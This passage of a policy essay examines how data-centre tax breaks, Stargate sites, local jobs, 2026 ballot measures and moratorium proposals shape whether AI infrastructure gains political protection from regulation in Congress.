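Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment depended on the exemption. If so, the state and its localities both gain. But the research foundation of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group, estimated that ending Ohio's exemption would reduce investment by only about a third. If that were true in Virginia, its localities would still gain, but the state would lose more than they gained. These thresholds are rough, because the department's estimate leaves out the cost of public services and counts taxes from jobs that might have stayed anyway.

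Loudoun therefore has a good reason to defend an exemption that taxpayers across Virginia pay for, much as a district with a fighter plant defends a programme that the whole country funds. Some counties do worse. Georgia's local governments lost about $136 million in sales tax in 2025 and had no choice under state law. A county that shares a regional sales tax but has no data centres can lose revenue and get no property tax in return.

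### Are states still competing?

Six of the seven states with the most data centres began 2026 with an exemption. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have since paused theirs, Virginia has added an electricity tax, and the governor of Texas wants a repeal. Only Georgia has left its exemption nearly intact. These established states seem to be rolling back an incentive they no longer need. They already have the fibre-optic cables, suppliers and trained workers, and the exemption costs them the most because they have the most equipment. Ohio's development director, Lydia Mihalik, said she did not think the exemption was "as much of a deciding factor going forward".

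California, the seventh, has never needed an exemption to attract data centres. But it has 11.7 per cent of the existing data centres in these seven states and only 3.7 per cent of the planned ones, which should worry the other six. Walczak thinks the full sales tax on equipment is one reason for the lower share, while admitting that California is expensive in other ways.

States with smaller data-centre industries are still using tax breaks to compete for projects. Kentucky created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, and a tax lawyer there told Leddy that dozens of data centres were on their way. South Dakota's legislators considered a new exemption in early 2026, according to *VT Data Center Overview* (McWard, 2026). A bill to repeal Indiana's exemption failed, and the state now has as many planned data centres as California.

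Still, when one state cuts back its tax break, others can more easily do the same. Technology companies had long defended their tax break in Virginia by threatening to build elsewhere, but E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that Senate Democrats thought the threat had weakened as other states considered restrictions of their own. The auditors based their figure of 90 per cent on the assumption that Virginia would drop its exemption while its rivals kept theirs. If Ohio, Arizona and Illinois also charge the tax, fewer companies have a reason to leave Virginia, and the state gains less by keeping its exemption.

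That suggests weaker competition among the large states, but not an agreement like the one Kansas and Missouri made to stop bidding in Kansas City. The governors of Ohio and Illinois can lift their pauses as easily as they imposed them, and the speaker of the Illinois House said a bill to impose the same pause did not have nearly enough votes. If Texas repeals its exemption in 2027 and new projects move to Kentucky and Indiana, the large states may well start bidding again.

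## Whether AI infrastructure wins the same protection in Congress

AI companies need more from government than tax breaks. Cities, counties and state utility regulators mostly decide whether a company can build a data centre and connect it to the grid. Federal officials decide which chips companies can export and which chip plants get subsidies. Some AI companies also want government contracts, and most would rather not face a strict law on what they can train or sell.

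Private investors pay for most data centres, so Congress seldom has to vote on AI infrastructure. Unlike a fighter programme, which stops if Congress doesn't fund it each year, a data centre keeps running unless a government acts against it. Political insurance for AI would therefore have to protect it from regulation instead of budget cuts.

Companies that want Congress to leave them alone need fewer supporters there than companies that need money every year. A new law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. The 40 senators who failed to save the F-22 in 2009 would have been only one vote short of blocking a new law.

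The same rule hurts them when they want Congress to act. In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws for up to ten years through the reconciliation bill that cut the clean-energy credits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were trying again by November.

### Seven sites in five states

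Stargate is a $500 billion project by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists three sites in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Their planned capacity is more than 9 gigawatts, not far below New York City's peak demand for electricity. In April 2026 only the site at Abilene, Texas, was running.

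The five states elect ten senators, but the seven sites can be in at most seven of the 435 House districts. Suppliers of generators, transformers and cables would add districts. But much of the money goes to chips, and most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan.

In September 2025 the companies said their newest sites would create more than 25,000 on-site jobs and tens of thousands elsewhere, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI's infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025). Figures for individual projects suggest that most on-site jobs will end when construction does. The table shows what companies or local officials have promised. The New Mexico figures come from a county presentation described in Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

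| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs on site |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate data centre, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2,500 | 800 |
| Stargate data centre, Saline, Michigan | more than 2,500 | 450 |
| Meta data centre, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 5,000 at the peak | about 500 |
| Intel chip plants, near Columbus, Ohio | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Anduril weapons plant, near Columbus, Ohio | – | 4,000 |

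The New Mexico and Michigan sites would have about 350 permanent workers per gigawatt. At that rate, all seven Stargate sites would employ roughly 3,100 people. Lockheed Martin counted 25,000 direct jobs on the F-22 in the year Congress stopped buying it.

OpenAI presents these projects much as Lockheed Martin presents the F-35. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) adds 1,500 "county-wide" jobs and 1,000 indirect ones to the 450 permanent jobs at Saline. If the three figures do not overlap, OpenAI is claiming about 6.6 jobs in total for each permanent job on site. OpenAI does not define the county-wide jobs, and if they include the 450, the ratio falls to 5.6. Lockheed Martin's ratio for the F-35, which Hartung called greatly exaggerated, was 3.8.

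The company also promises benefits besides jobs. It projects $1 billion in tax revenue over the length of the lease, and with its partners it is giving $10 million to improve a local recreation centre. More than 400,000 Michigan students can share up to $45 million of credit for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which is only about $110 each for one academic year. But the credit reaches students across the state, while the campus is in one district.

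OpenAI also makes its case to politicians in person. It announced the 2025 expansion at Abilene alongside Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Jodey Arrington, both Texas Republicans, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). Cruz had defended the Space Launch System a few months earlier. Gretchen Whitmer, Michigan's Democratic governor, took part in the Michigan groundbreaking in June 2026.

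OpenAI's list of states has varied, like Lockheed Martin's. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* includes Ohio among the states with announced sites, but its *Stargate Community* (2026) omits Ohio from a list of states with sites under development. In satellite images of Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI found cleared land but no large data centre under construction, which may explain the difference. The site is mainly a factory for servers and other equipment, which may give the town steadier work than a data centre would.

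### Chip plants and a weapons factory

Chip plants employ more people permanently, and Congress helped pay for them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a tax credit worth 25 per cent of the investment in a plant. The four largest grants, to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung, were for plants in seven states.

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it, and in July the reconciliation law that cut the clean-energy credits raised the chip credit to 35 per cent. Chip and clean-energy companies had both planned large factories in Republican districts, so local investment alone cannot explain the different results. Seventeen Republican senators had voted for the CHIPS Act and none for the clean-energy law, and members of both parties wanted to depend less on chips from East Asia.

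The CHIPS Act stayed in force, but the terms of its funding changed. In August 2025 the Trump administration used Intel's unpaid grants to fund part of a government stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The grants also did not guarantee that jobs would arrive on time. Intel had already postponed the opening of its first Ohio plant to 2030 or 2031.

Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons that use AI, is more like the F-35 programme because its main customer is the Pentagon. In January 2025 it announced a plant near Columbus costing about $1 billion, which will give Ohio's senators and the local House members a reason to defend Anduril's orders in the yearly defence bills. But the plant's 4,000 jobs are in one place, so the protection resembles what NASA gained by choosing Houston more than what the F-35 gains from its network of suppliers. It will be strongest when an Ohioan sits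 on a committee that handles the defence bills. If the factory can switch between types of drone, its workers will also care less about which one Congress buys.

### When spreading the work spreads the bill

Individual taxpayers barely notice the cost of a fighter, but if data centres raise electricity prices, households see it on every bill. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) cites a poll in which nearly two thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the effect on energy prices.

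Suppose a utility serves ten districts with 300,000 households each, and a new data centre adds $3 a month to every household's bill, or $10.8 million a year in each district. If the data centre pays $50 million a year in local tax, the district that hosts it gains a net $39.2 million and the other nine lose $10.8 million each. Splitting the data centre equally among the ten districts would give each $5 million in tax, so each would lose a net $5.8 million, and the one district that had a financial reason to defend the project would now have a reason to oppose it.

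But if the company pays for the extra power and grid equipment, every district gains from having part of the data centre. Companies therefore have a political reason to cover those costs even where no law requires it. At Saline, OpenAI promises that local customers will pay nothing towards the infrastructure.

Congress has tried to write similar promises into law. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would make states consider charging data centres the full cost of grid upgrades, though states could still decide against it. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that the original bill covered any very large user of electricity, but a committee narrowed it to data centres, and groups representing steelmakers and other heavy users then dropped their objections. The bill's backers gained support by sparing other industries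 a share of the cost, rather than by spreading work across more places as the F-35's backers did.

Senate Democrats blocked the House-passed data centre bill because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating a broader bill, which would speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and make data centres pay for their power and grid upgrades.

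That vote doesn't reliably show which senators were protecting data centres. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists senators from Virginia, New Mexico and Wisconsin, all of which have large projects. But No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign hostile to data centres, also used its *BAAJA Vote Tracker* to urge visitors to lobby senators against ending debate on the bill. A senator could therefore oppose the bill because it made data centres pay or because it helped companies build them.

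### The votes in Ohio and Texas

Ohio has more than 200 operating data centres, as well as the Intel and Anduril projects and the server factory at Lordstown, so it would be a good candidate if local investment in AI could win over a state. Yet Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures on data centres in the elections of 3 November 2026, and 21 of them were in Ohio. Voters across the country backed restrictions or bans in all but one of the 41.

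Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. By April, Lordstown had banned further data centres. These places may not be typical, since residents are most likely to organize a vote where they already oppose a project. Some of the measures elsewhere were only advisory. But an October poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so the opposition extends beyond those towns.

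The same issue played a part in Ohio's Senate race. The Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Husted had supported data centres as lieutenant governor, though he was also the lead sponsor of the Senate version of the House's electricity bill. Democrats won control of both chambers that night, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. Still, Husted's bill suggests he did not think promising jobs would be enough to satisfy voters.

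Texas has three Stargate sites, and Cruz told visitors to Abilene that it was "ground zero for AI", according to The Land's *OpenAI announces plans for data center in Ohio*. Fourteen months later, Texas elected a Democratic senator, James Talarico, who wants to end the state's data centre tax exemption. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A Texas organizer says in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) that rural voters connected the tax breaks with school closures.

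House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana, by contrast, told the House that extra tax revenue from the data centre in Richland Parish had paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for local teachers. Both accounts can be right, because the parish keeps its local taxes while the whole state bears the cost of an exemption.

### The moratorium gains supporters

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a moratorium in June (Siegel 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo 2026) found little support for the idea in Congress.

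The elections brought in more supporters of the moratorium. On 17 November Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called for it alongside other members and two newly elected Democrats, one of them from Michigan, where OpenAI had broken ground in June. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) also quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair an appropriations subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged Senate colleagues to act before their party lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

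The change of majority may matter more than the number of supporters. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, still opposes a pause. But Democrats will choose the committee's chair in January, and the Republican chairs who helped to protect SLS will lose their posts too. Companies that cultivated a few powerful Republicans will need new allies. Some Democrats also plan to investigate the companies. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising enough subpoenas to require "new forests". A committee majority can issue subpoenas without 60 votes on the Senate floor.

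A national moratorium would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. State legislators do not face those obstacles, and members in New York, Georgia and Vermont introduced moratorium bills early in 2026. A state or town can stop a project even if every member of Congress supports it.

### Five conditions, applied to data centres

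Data centres do not meet the condition of needing regular federal votes, but this does not hurt them the way it hurt the clean-energy credits. They already have what they need to operate, so delay in Congress usually helps them. Their risk comes from thousands of separate local decisions. The F-22 did well in committee but lost when the whole Senate voted on it alone. A vote on one data centre in one town is even harder to win by bargaining, because the company has no larger package to put it in.

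Whether AI infrastructure provides lasting, visible jobs depends on which workers are counted. Few people work in a finished data centre, but construction workers can move from one site to the next. A series of sites can therefore provide continuing work, much as a production line does, and a moratorium would end it. OpenAI has a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, whose members could lobby Democrats against a moratorium, as the Machinists did for the F-35. Apollo's history suggests that such support will weaken as construction slows. A county with a finished data centre may not object to a moratorium, since it could keep the tax revenue from it while other counties lost new projects.

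A data centre can keep its value to a town even if it loses a particular tenant. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft then arranged to use a neighbouring 900-megawatt site, so local builders may have lost very little. This leaves OpenAI with weak protection, because a member of Congress could support rules that hurt one AI company and expect another to take over its buildings. A moratorium on all new AI data centres would rule out such a replacement.

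The executive branch is the industry's strongest protection. Trump has pushed for more data centres and wrote online that communities opposed to them must want to be "backwards and poor". More than 300 companies, utilities and other groups have signed a White House pledge on electricity costs. However, his support does not extend to every use of the data centres. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord on superintelligence called for steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

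Opposition to AI data centres crosses party lines. A University of Massachusetts poll in August found that 65 per cent of respondents would oppose one in their community, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. Republican candidates therefore had a local reason to depart from Trump's position, and Democrats had to choose between angry residents and construction unions. Everett (2026) reports in *Britt* that Republican senator Katie Britt wanted Congress to turn the White House pledge into law, which let her respond to voters without opposing Trump or data centres.

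Rivalry with China may protect the industry more than any of these local interests, because it also matters to members with no projects at home. Representative Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the electricity bill, told the House that the alternative to building more power was to depend on countries like China. Apollo had similar support while the Soviet Union was ahead in space. But a member can accept this argument and still insist that the companies pay for their own power.

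### Would more data centres make AI harder to regulate?

AI infrastructure may win the same protection in Congress. More counties may come to depend on data centres for revenue as heavily as Loudoun County, Virginia, does. Construction unions will want more projects, and investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars will fight any law that leaves the buildings idle. If Congress waits several years to regulate AI, it will face more of these defenders, who could block a law with the support of a minority of senators.

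This argument is persuasive for a law that would close existing data centres, but much weaker for rules on AI models. The Abilene data centre trains new systems and runs existing ones for users. If Congress required OpenAI to test a new system for three months before releasing it, the servers could keep running the old one and the county could keep collecting taxes. SLS contractors accepted losing the rocket's upgrades when they could expect other work, and county officials may care just as little about which AI model runs in a local building.

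A rule that sharply reduced demand for computing, by contrast, might lead companies to cancel new data center campuses, and construction workers would notice the lost work. It is hard to predict whether slower AI development would have this effect, because companies could use the spare capacity to sell more of their existing products.

Data centres have also given people who worry about AI new allies, which is a larger problem for the argument. A homeowner angry about her electricity bill may have no opinion on how companies train AI, but the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would use her anger to get a safety law by stopping construction until Congress passes one. If the moratorium became law, companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to help write the safeguards. Each additional site could add to the pressure for a safety law.

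Congress could also satisfy the homeowner without regulating AI. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reports that the House voted on electricity costs in September, with no vote on AI regulation in prospect. More than 100 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until it advanced AI safeguards. Johnson had said that the companies were responsible for safety, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). Members who want to avoid the harder subject of AI regulation can point voters to a bill about power lines instead.

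The 2026 evidence therefore counts against the idea that spreading data centres protects AI from regulation in general. Opposition to the buildings was widespread, and local benefits did not prevent it in two states with a great deal of investment. The evidence is less informative about what will happen once hundreds of counties depend on the taxes, because many of the largest sites are still under construction.

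### What slower AI development would require from Congress

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean controlling when companies develop systems above a given level of capability. Such controls could leave data centres open while limiting what companies train in them.

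Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that a law include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. He also wants to limit how fast AI is used to build more powerful AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The government could block training it judged too risky. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

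Congress already has a narrower proposal to start from. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an AI law that would override state AI laws for three years. A commentary by the legal research group LawAI says the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support it. This suggests that a frightening new capability can change a legislator's position without any change in jobs in their district.

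Overriding state laws may be the hardest part of a bargain. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wants existing state rules to stay unless Congress passes a law at least as strict as the company's own proposal, which includes fines tied to worldwide revenue. Companies that prefer a weak national law have a reason to seek a broad override, but the 99 to 1 vote of 2025 shows that this can fail badly when the law offers little in return.

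Even after Congress passed the law, an agency that tested models or supervised evaluators would probably need an appropriation every year, as the F-35 does. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal the law could still weaken the agency by cutting its budget. Its staff would probably work in a few offices, so few members of Congress would have agency jobs at home to defend when they voted on its funding.
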